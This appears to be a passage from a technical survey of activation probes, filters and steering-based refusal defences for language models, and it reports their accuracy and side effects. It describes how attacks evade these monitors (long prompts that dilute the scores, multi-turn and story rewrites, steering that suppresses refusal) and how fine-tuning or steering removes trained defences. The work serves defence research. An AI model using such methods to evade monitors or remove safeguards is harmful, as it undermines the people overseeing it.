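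*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports more favourable results. Its probes, trained on synthetic data, had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real datasets they had not seen. The two studies detect different properties, train on different data and use different measures. Wang, Wei and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, while AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts. If every score drops on a new dataset, a probe can still rank the prompts well but miss nearly all the harmful ones, so a misplaced threshold may explain part of the collapse.

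### Long texts and new formats

A check that averages over tokens can miss a short harmful request in a long text. Suppose a probe flags any prompt with an average token score above 0. A harmful request of 20 tokens scores 2 per token, so the probe flags it. If the same request comes with 980 tokens of ordinary code that score −0.5 each, the average drops to −0.45 and the prompt passes. Averaging token embeddings into a sentence embedding weakens the signal in the same way.

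Google DeepMind measured this with prompts that included whole code repositories and were often nearly a million tokens long. The table shows error rates in percent for a linear probe that averages over all tokens, a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

| Error | Average over all tokens | Ten-token windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
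|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Existing jailbreaks missed | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.50 | 1.23 | 0.70 |

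The ten-token windows almost solved the length problem without any long prompts in training. Using only the highest-scoring tokens is riskier because a long harmless text has many tokens, any of which could score high. One probe of that kind caught every long attack but also flagged 43.97% of ordinary long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

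Shifts other than length also caused errors. The window probe still missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several turns and more than 40% of those rewritten as stories. The language model did better on both, but neither the probe nor the model would be adequate on its own against someone who keeps trying. Deliberate evasion is even harder to prevent, and the Google DeepMind researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

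Embedding filters have the same difficulty with unfamiliar formats. Reflex-Guard gave such low scores to one type of structured prompt that Ahmed and colleagues had to lower the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 to detect it well. A threshold that low will also catch more harmless prompts. The tests used an English embedding model and did not cover other languages or multi-turn conversations, so the 95.9% detection rate doesn't apply to those.

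### Reading harmfulness instead of refusal

Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness score into a check called Latent Guard. It computes the score at the last token of the request, where they had found that activations reflect whether the request is harmful more than whether the model refuses it. The score's two reference centres come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Latent Guard averages the score over all layers and flags the request if the result is above 0. The check needs almost no extra computation and finishes before the reply begins.

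The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) on requests that the main model had handled wrongly. The table gives the percentage each check classified correctly, with Llama Guard 3 first and Latent Guard second.

| Requests | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with an optimised string | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 91.0 | 97.8 / 100.0 |
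| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 0.0 / 41.6 | 6.8 / 65.0 | 17.8 / 75.0 |
| Jailbreaks with a template | 76.0 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 100.0 | 91.4 / 53.5 |
| Harmless requests refused | 84.4 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 78.5 | 50.0 / 91.6 |
| Harmful requests answered | 45.5 / 93.9 | 37.3 / 59.3 | 59.4 / 54.6 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three. It improved most on persuasion jailbreaks, though it still missed 25% to 58% of them. The detector should also keep working after further training on harmful examples, because that training barely changes the harmfulness scores. The comparison doesn't show how often the detector would flag ordinary requests, because the only ones it includes are those the main model got wrong.

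Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) got less encouraging results in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, a larger retest of Latent Guard and other ways of reading activations on 15 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used rewritten requests, some with persuasive framing or jailbreak-style text. In every model, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked requests by harm better than the original Latent Guard. Trained probes at the same token also beat Latent Guard, but they did only about as well as classifiers trained on sentence embeddings of the same examples. Reading the main model's activations at that token therefore gave no clear advantage over using a separate embedding model.

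#### The effect of where a check reads

The retest also compared monitors that read the embedding at the last token of the request with monitors that read it at the last token before the reply. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused. Monitors reading the last token before the reply caught 44% of harmful requests, while the model refused 32%. Those reading the last token of the request caught fewer than the model refused.

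Detection was better at the later position, but the score there was less independent of the model's own refusals. To measure this, the researchers took requests that one of two models refused and the other answered. If a score depends only on the text, both models' scores rank these requests in the same order. If that order matches the first model's refusals 70% of the time, it matches the second's only 30% of the time. The researchers add the two shares and subtract 1, which gives 0 in this case. If each model's score matches its own refusals 70% of the time, the result is 0.4.

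Scores at the last token of the request were largely independent of whether the model refused, while scores just before the reply were correlated with refusal. Zhao and colleagues found this separation in smaller models. This result extends it to larger ones, although the evidence comes from prediction rather than steering.

A monitor that tracks the model's tendency to refuse can catch requests the model nearly refused, but not those it is fully willing to answer. Suppose a model refuses 32 of 100 harmful requests, and a monitor flags 28 of these and 16 of the other 68. The monitor catches 44, and its advantage over the model's own refusals comes entirely from requests the model answered. The experiment used phrase matching to identify answered requests, and many of the replies behind the monitors' gain were hedged, sanitised or refusals in other words. The improvement from 32% to 44% therefore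 partly reflects refusals that the scoring missed.

Which layer a check reads also matters. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) plotted activations for 60 harmless, 60 harmful and 60 jailbreak prompts. In early layers, the jailbreak prompts lay close to the plain harmful ones. In the final layer, they lay between the harmful and harmless prompts, where they would be harder for a probe to classify. An early layer may therefore be a better place to look for jailbreaks, though this evidence comes from a small set of plots.

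### Which checks survive steering

Steering the main model affects a check only if it changes what the check reads. The table follows from how the models compute.

| Check | What steering can change |
|---|---|
| Separate filter on the request | Nothing, because the request stays the same |
| Separate filter on the reply | Only the text of the reply |
| Probe on the request, at a layer before the steered one | Nothing |
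| Probe at the steered layer or later | The activations and possibly the score |
| Probe on an unsteered copy of the model | Only the text the copy reads |

A probe is most vulnerable when steering moves activations along the direction the probe reads. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) used the same directions in Llama 3.1 8B both to detect and to produce behaviours.

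Refusal steering should affect a probe for harmfulness less. The harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, so at the steered layer a push along one moves the activation only about a tenth as far along the other, though later layers could increase the effect. Averaging scores over all layers gives Latent Guard some further protection. If the 20 layers before the push each score 0.1 and the 12 affected layers each fall to −0.1, the average is still positive, at 0.025. If the affected layers fall to −0.2, the average is −0.0125 and the request passes.

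One alternative is to run the same text through an unsteered copy of the model and read the copy's activations. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this could work. Its monitors were trained to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Monitors that read activations from the original run had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Those that read activations from the same text with different formatting or an added system message did almost as well, with the best at most 0.014 lower. These tests did not involve refusal or steering against it, and using a second copy would mean processing every text twice.

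Steering can also leave detectable traces. Oldfield and colleagues added a random vector to a model's activations and found that a monitor could tell whether the vector had been added or subtracted. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained seven models to report when they were being steered. The best model detected 95.5% of cases involving new concepts, with no false alarms on unsteered inputs. But the trained models were easier to steer than the originals, so detecting the steering didn't help them resist it.

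Steering the main model does not change the accuracy of a separate filter on the request, but it may make the system as a whole less safe. If the filter misses 5% of harmful requests and the main model refuses 90% of those, 0.5% of harmful requests get an answer. If steering cuts the model's refusal rate to 10%, that share rises to 4.5%. A filter on the reply can catch some of these answers because it reads what the steered model wrote.

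## Defences that act on internal representations

Developers can strengthen refusal with the same kinds of activation shift that weaken it. Some defences adjust the activations while the model is answering and leave its weights unchanged. Others train the model beforehand to refuse even when something disturbs its activations.

### Adding a refusal vector to every request

The simplest run-time defence adds a refusal vector on every request. Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Always Refuse*, computed one from about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts and added it to Llama 3.1 8B's activations during the opening tokens of each reply. On 2,000 harmful requests with jailbreak-style wording, refusals rose from 45.1% to 68.6%. On 210 harmless requests with similar wording, they rose from 5.2% to 7.1%, about four more refusals. A system prompt telling the model to act responsibly raised refusals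 of the harmful requests to only 49.9%, and refusals of the harmless ones to 6.7%.

The side effects look small, but 210 requests are too few to measure them precisely, and the study didn't test abilities such as mathematics. Steering worked best when the harmful purpose was explicit. Its failures were typically on technical questions that could also have an innocent purpose.

### Switching refusal on with a condition

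Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add the refusal vector only when a request meets a condition. Their method, CAST, uses a second vector, the condition vector, to represent a kind of request, such as harmful ones. At a chosen layer, CAST takes the part of the activation that lies along the condition vector and computes its cosine similarity with the whole activation. The steering rule is then:

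new activation = activation + switch × coefficient × refusal vector

The switch is 1 if the similarity is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the condition vector is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. For the activation (3, 4), the part along the condition vector is (3, 0), and the similarity is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6, so steering is on. For (1, 5), the similarity is about 0.2, so steering is off. The activation (−3, 4) also has a similarity of 0.6, because the check measures how much of an activation lies along the condition vector, whether that part points in the same direction as the vector or the opposite one.

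To build a condition vector for harm, the researchers generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random everyday instruction. They then searched for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separated the two sets. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the best rule was to steer whenever the similarity fell below 0.048. Reversing the comparison applies steering to the requests it previously skipped, so developers can also write rules such as "refuse anything that isn't about legal advice". They can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and adult content.

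Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 new harmful requests and 500 new harmless ones. In all seven models, it raised refusals of the harmful requests and left refusals of the harmless ones largely unchanged, whereas the same refusal vector without a condition raised both. The test requests came from the same two sources as the examples used to build the condition vector, so the condition may have detected differences between the datasets, as the probes tested by Wang, Wei and colleagues did.

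A later comparison supports this concern. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) ran CAST on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 74.6% to 0.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.9% to 1.1% in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Llama, it found that the switch had treated many mathematics questions as harmful. *HARC* reports running CAST on the same two models, where accuracy on part of GSM8K fell only from 74.4% to 58.0% in Llama and from 80.8% to 76.4% in Qwen. But its description of the set-up mentions no condition vector, so it may have tested ordinary refusal steering. Each paper was comparing CAST with its own method. Someone deploying CAST would need to check the switch on the full range of requests that users send.

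### Steering only activations that lean towards refusal

A gate can use the refusal direction itself to decide when to steer. It measures the activation's projection on that direction, which is its score along it, and keeps only the positive part:

gated shift = max(0, projection) × refusal direction

A projection of 1.5 gives a shift of 1.5 towards refusal, and a projection of −0.4 gives none.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, June 2026) uses this gate in MARS, a method for models that take images and video as well as text. MARS then rescales the shift so that its length equals the distance from the activation to the nearer of two reference points, the average activation for accepted text requests and the average for refused ones. This is meant to avoid moving activations far outside the region the model normally uses.

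The rescaling also removes the link between the size of the projection and the size of the shift, so MARS in effect switches on when the projection rises above zero. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the reference points are (−1, 0) and (3, 0). The activation (1.5, 2) has a projection of 1.5 and is 2.5 from the nearer point, so it moves 2.5 towards refusal. The activation (0.1, 2) has a projection of only 0.1, just enough to open the gate, but it is 2.3 from the nearer point and moves almost as far.

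D'Incà and colleagues computed the refusal direction from text alone, because unsafe images are harder to collect. They found that images tended to push activations towards refusal whether or not they were safe. To correct this, MARS subtracts the average activation for a set of randomly coloured images with no content. Without this correction, the Molmo2 model refused 99.2% of safe images.

The table gives percentages before and after MARS. The last column is accuracy on MMMU, a set of test questions about images from many academic subjects.

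| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

The gains are large, although the researchers counted refusals by phrase matching. The measured side effects depend on the test. Qwen3.5 refused almost no safe images but lost a quarter of its accuracy on MMMU, while InternVL kept its accuracy but refused one safe image in ten. A developer who ran only one of these tests would have missed a serious problem in one of the models.

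MARS also increased refusals on unsafe videos paired with harmless-looking prompts, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL.

The gate contributed little. D'Incà and colleagues removed it in three models, so that activations with a negative projection moved away from refusal instead of staying unchanged. Refusal rates hardly changed, and accuracy on a harder version of MMMU fell by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. Correcting for the effect of images and choosing the right layer mattered much more.

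### Leaving harmless activations unchanged

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the switch with a steering rule that gives almost no shift on harmless requests. The rule multiplies the activation by a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one vector into another:

new activation = activation + coefficient × (matrix × activation)

The researchers want the matrix to turn every harmless activation into zero and every harmful one into the refusal vector. To meet the first requirement, they make the matrix respond only to directions along which the harmless activations have no component, so it does not affect harmless requests. These directions make up the null space of the harmless activations.

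Suppose the harmless activations are (2, 0) and (5, 0), the harmful ones are (2, 3) and (4, 3), and the refusal vector is (−1, 2). Harmless activations have nothing in the second coordinate, so the rule can use it freely:

shift = (second coordinate / 3) × (−1, 2)

The rule adds the full refusal vector to both harmful activations and nothing to the two harmless ones. A new harmless request with activation (3, 0.3) would get a tenth of the vector, probably too little to matter. But a harmful request disguised so well that its activation is (6, 0) would get none of it, so the rule depends on harmful requests producing different activations from harmless ones.

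In a real model, the researchers compute the null space from a sample of harmless activations. They then fit the rest of the matrix to harmful activations by least squares, with a penalty that keeps the matrix's entries small. A large sample is likely to vary at least slightly in every direction, which would leave no exact null space. The shift on harmless requests is therefore close to zero but not exactly zero, and the constraint covers only requests similar to those in the sample.

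Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer induced refusal more reliably than other steering methods across a range of jailbreaks, while largely preserving general abilities. In their plots, the partial removal method from *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* visibly moved harmless activations, while AlphaSteer hardly moved them. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that its own method, which sets the steering strength separately for each token, balanced safety and accuracy better than AlphaSteer in all three models tested. AlphaSteer did especially badly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Each group's results favour its own method, and the disagreement suggests that the constraint on harmless activations doesn't guarantee good results in every model.

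### From bare refusals to safe alternatives

A safe refusal can still be of little use to the person who asked. Kwon and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B often met harmful requests with a stock line such as "I can't answer that", and that several steering methods still produced many such replies. Their method, ALTSTEER, is meant to produce replies that refuse, explain the danger and suggest something safe. SafeSteer, by contrast, steers towards safe content without trying to keep the refusal.

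ALTSTEER first computes the cosine similarity between the activation at the prompt's last token and a refusal vector, averaged over all layers. It steers only if the average is positive. It then uses a second vector for alternatives. To compute that vector, the researchers gave the model the same harmful requests with two different instructions. One asked for a refusal with a reason and a safe suggestion, and the other asked for a bare refusal. The researchers took the difference in mean activations between the two and removed its component along the refusal vector.

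The strengths of the two vectors change as the model writes. With the settings for Llama, after *i* tokens they are:

refusal strength = 1.5 × (1 − √(*i* / 512))

alternative strength = 1 × (1 + √(*i* / 512))

The refusal vector starts at a strength of 1.5, falls to 0.75 after 128 tokens, and reaches zero at the limit of 512 tokens. The other vector's strength rises from 1 to 1.5 over the first 128 tokens. The reply should therefore open with a refusal and move on to a suggestion.

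On four sets of harmful requests, the share of Llama's replies that offered an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%. Among those replies, the share that contained something unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. As a share of all replies, those with a safe alternative therefore rose from about 22% to 61%, and those with an unsafe one from about 2% to 13%. With the alternative vector alone, 24.9% of the replies that offered an alternative contained unsafe content, so the refusal vector does limit the problem.

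Qwen 2.5 7B already offered alternatives in 89.8% of its replies, and ALTSTEER lowered its share of safe replies from 84.3% to 83.1%. The method is useful mainly for models that give curt refusals.

Steering had almost no effect on harmless requests. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.6% to 74.3%, and it answered 93.6% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in XSTest with and without steering. The gate opened for 76.5% of harmful requests in Llama, and 95.9% of the requests that opened it were harmful.

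ALTSTEER didn't make Llama refuse more often. On JailbreakBench, for example, refusals went from 93% to 92%. The gate opens when activations already lean towards refusal, so the method mostly changes the form of refusals the model would have given anyway. A jailbreak that suppresses the refusal signal could leave the gate closed. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge the unsafe alternatives, and say that having a model rewrite flagged replies might give better results but would take more computation.

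### Suppressing the harmful answer as well

Adding a refusal signal may not be enough if other signals still strongly favour a harmful answer. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses features from sparse autoencoders to strengthen the refusal signal and suppress the competing ones. The model first writes the beginning of a reply without steering. The method then uses gradients to find the features that most supported this beginning, and sets them to zero while the model writes a new reply. For the first few tokens of the new reply, it also strengthens features that are typically active during refusals.

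To test this, the researchers wrote 900 harmful requests hidden in plausible tasks, such as money laundering presented as fundraising for a film. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B-Base in percent. "Broken" replies are degenerate text, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA are tests of knowledge and reasoning. CorrSteer-A is an earlier method that picks features by how strongly they correlate with refusal.

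| Steering | Harmful replies | Safe refusals | Broken replies | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 46.3 | 42.0 |
| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 45.4 | 35.1 |
| REINS with a gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 2.3 | 49.9 | 40.0 |

CorrSteer-A halved the harmful replies, but a fifth of its output was broken text, which a judge that scored only harmfulness would have counted as a success. REINS got most of its improvement from real refusals, but it lowered the score on each ability test by about 5 percentage points. The gated version removed almost all of that loss by applying REINS only if the features active in the prompt are similar enough to a pattern typical of harmful prompts.

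Such a gate can easily tell examination questions from harmful requests, because the two look nothing alike. A harder test used harmless requests that shared the topics and framing of the harmful ones. REINS made the model refuse more of these, while the gated version refused about as many as the original model did.

The starting rate of 90.3% is high partly because the researchers rewrote the requests until this same unsteered model usually answered them, and partly because a base model has had no safety training. On three existing sets of harmful requests, the unsteered model gave harmful replies about half the time, and REINS again reduced them substantially. Ding and colleagues ran all their tests on small models.

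### Training a model to refuse under disturbance

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. For jailbreaks, this normally involves running an attack repeatedly during training to find new prompts, and finding a single prompt can take thousands of runs of the model. Disturbing the activations directly takes much less computation.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, first tested whether such a disturbance resembles a jailbreak. They collected four kinds of successful jailbreaks on three models and found that the average shift these caused in activations pointed broadly against the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its average for harmful requests without a jailbreak, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. This fits the transfer results of Ball,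 Kreuter and Panickssery, and is subject to the same reservation about general pushes towards refusal.

Their training method removes the refusal signal from harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse them anyway. The disturbance is:

new activation = activation − component along the refusal direction + average component for harmless requests

In the toy example used earlier to estimate a direction, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the three harmless requests scored 1.4 on average. The harmful request (5, 4) scored 6.2. The disturbance moves it to (2.12, 0.16), which scores 1.4, the same as the harmless average. To refuse it, the model has to use whatever other signs of harm remain in its activations.

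The program recomputes the refusal direction for every batch of training examples, using new random samples of harmful and harmless requests, because training can move the refusal signal to a new direction. The model could then easily withstand the removal of the old one. Yu and colleagues report that the method made a range of attacks less successful on all three models, preserved general abilities and took considerably less computation than earlier adversarial training.

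*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a more general method, which searches for the disturbance instead of fixing it in advance. Each prompt comes with one harmless reply and one harmful reply. The method looks for a disturbance to the residual stream, within a length limit, that makes the harmful reply more likely. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the harmless reply despite the disturbance.

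In the earlier toy example, the activation (2, 1) lay a distance of 1 inside the refusal region. With a limit of 0.5, even the worst change leaves it inside, so the model already refuses. With a limit of 1.5, the worst change takes it 0.5 beyond the boundary, and training adjusts the weights until the model refuses there too. A real boundary isn't a straight line, so the program searches for the worst change in small steps and shortens the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. This method doesn't train the model on changes larger than the limit.

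### Coupling harmfulness and refusal

A role-play jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal intact. The training method in *HARC*, published in July 2026, tries to make the two signals rise together, so that a model that represents a request as harmful will also refuse it. The method measures harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last marker after it, as cosine similarities with the two directions. For a harmful request, it adds this penalty to the training objective:

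penalty = max(0, 0.5 − harmfulness) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal)

Under the role-play jailbreak, the harmfulness signal might be 0.6 and the refusal signal 0.1. The penalty is then 0 + 0.4, and training reduces it by raising the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the method penalises any positive value of either signal. It applies similar penalties to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, where a harmfulness signal often returns even if the jailbreak suppressed it in the prompt.

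The formula links the two signals only indirectly, as the researchers say, by training both to be high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones. Two further parts of the objective train the model to refuse harmful requests in its written output and to keep its output on harmless ones close to the original. Training changes only about 84 million added weights, equal to about 1% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B.

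The table compares HARC with other training methods on that model. A judge model rated each reply to a jailbreak from 1 to 5, and the attack score is the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 could mean that every reply got a 2, or that a quarter got a 5 and the rest a 1, so it is not the share of attacks that succeeded. The harmless requests come from XSTest and CoCoNot, and the last column averages five tests of ability.

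| Training | Attack score | XSTest refused (%) | CoCoNot refused (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9 | 7.4 | 0.668 |
| Example replies only | 0.157 | 23.9 | 27.5 | 0.647 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 0.666 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8 | 80.5 | 0.551 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 0.670 |
| HARC, then preference training | 0.015 | 10.0 | 19.5 | 0.660 |

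Circuit breakers and RepBend also train the model to change its internal representations of harmful content, but they affect more of the activation than HARC does. RepBend had a slightly lower attack score than HARC but made the model refuse most harmless requests. HARC gave the best overall balance. Its results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, where it lowered the attack score from 0.632 to 0.133. Adding preference training, which rewards safe replies over unsafe ones, helped Llama but raised Qwen's attack score to 0.260.

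The researchers also tested what each part contributes, using three of the four jailbreaks. The penalties roughly halved Llama's attack score, from 0.233 to 0.120. The case for applying them to both the prompt and the reply is weaker. Applying them to the prompt alone gave Llama the same attack score and changed the number of needless refusals on XSTest by about one. In Qwen, the prompt-only version had a lower attack score than the full version but produced more needless refusals.

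HARC had the least effect on jailbreaks that disguise a request as computer code, lowering the attack score only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama. The activations for these prompts have almost no component along either direction, so training has little to amplify. A gate that uses the same directions would probably miss these prompts too.

The method also worked on larger models. The attack score fell from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers say needless refusals stayed close to their original level, but on CoCoNot they rose from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B.

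### Who can remove a defence

Users of a hosted model can't switch off a run-time defence, because it runs on the provider's computers. The provider can also adjust it quickly without retraining the model, for example by changing CAST's threshold. But the defence isn't part of the weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the gate or the refusal vector. A provider that lets users add their own steering vectors also weakens the protection, since even vectors with harmless purposes can reduce refusal.

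A trained defence is part of the model's weights, so it protects every copy of the model, but anyone who has the weights can change it by further training. When the researchers trained the HARC version of Llama on harmful requests with harmful answers, its protection was gone after about 160 examples, roughly as fast as with ordinary refusal training. Circuit breakers still gave partial protection until about 400 examples. RepBend's protection survived this test, but RepBend had made the model refuse nearly everything. The researchers suggest that HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of the model's representations, and that this is also why it does little damage to other abilities.

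Steering can get past a trained defence without retraining the model. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu used it to raise the share of harmful requests answered by a model with latent adversarial training from 0% to 91%. One possible reason is that the steering vector was larger than the disturbances added to the model's internal activations during that training.

### Attackers who know the defence

Fixed sets of jailbreaks test a defence against attacks written without knowledge of it. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs prompts to get around it. Against a gated defence, they would look for wording that keeps the gate closed and still gets a harmful answer.

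None of the figures above for prompt attacks comes from a test of this kind. *HARC* states this limitation. Its tests even seem to leave out the adaptation that is normally part of PAIR, a jailbreak in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's replies. The researchers took their test prompts from each attack's published set, so the prompts were probably never adapted to the defended model. Ding and colleagues did rewrite their prompts, but to defeat the model without REINS.

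In the closest tests, someone retrained or steered the defended model. Both methods require the weights, and neither was designed around the particular defence, but retraining undid HARC and steering got past latent adversarial training. A fair test of a gate for a hosted model would let testers see the gate's score for each prompt and rewrite the prompt as often as they liked. It would count only replies that are both harmful and useful, since wording that hides a request from the gate may also make the model misunderstand it.
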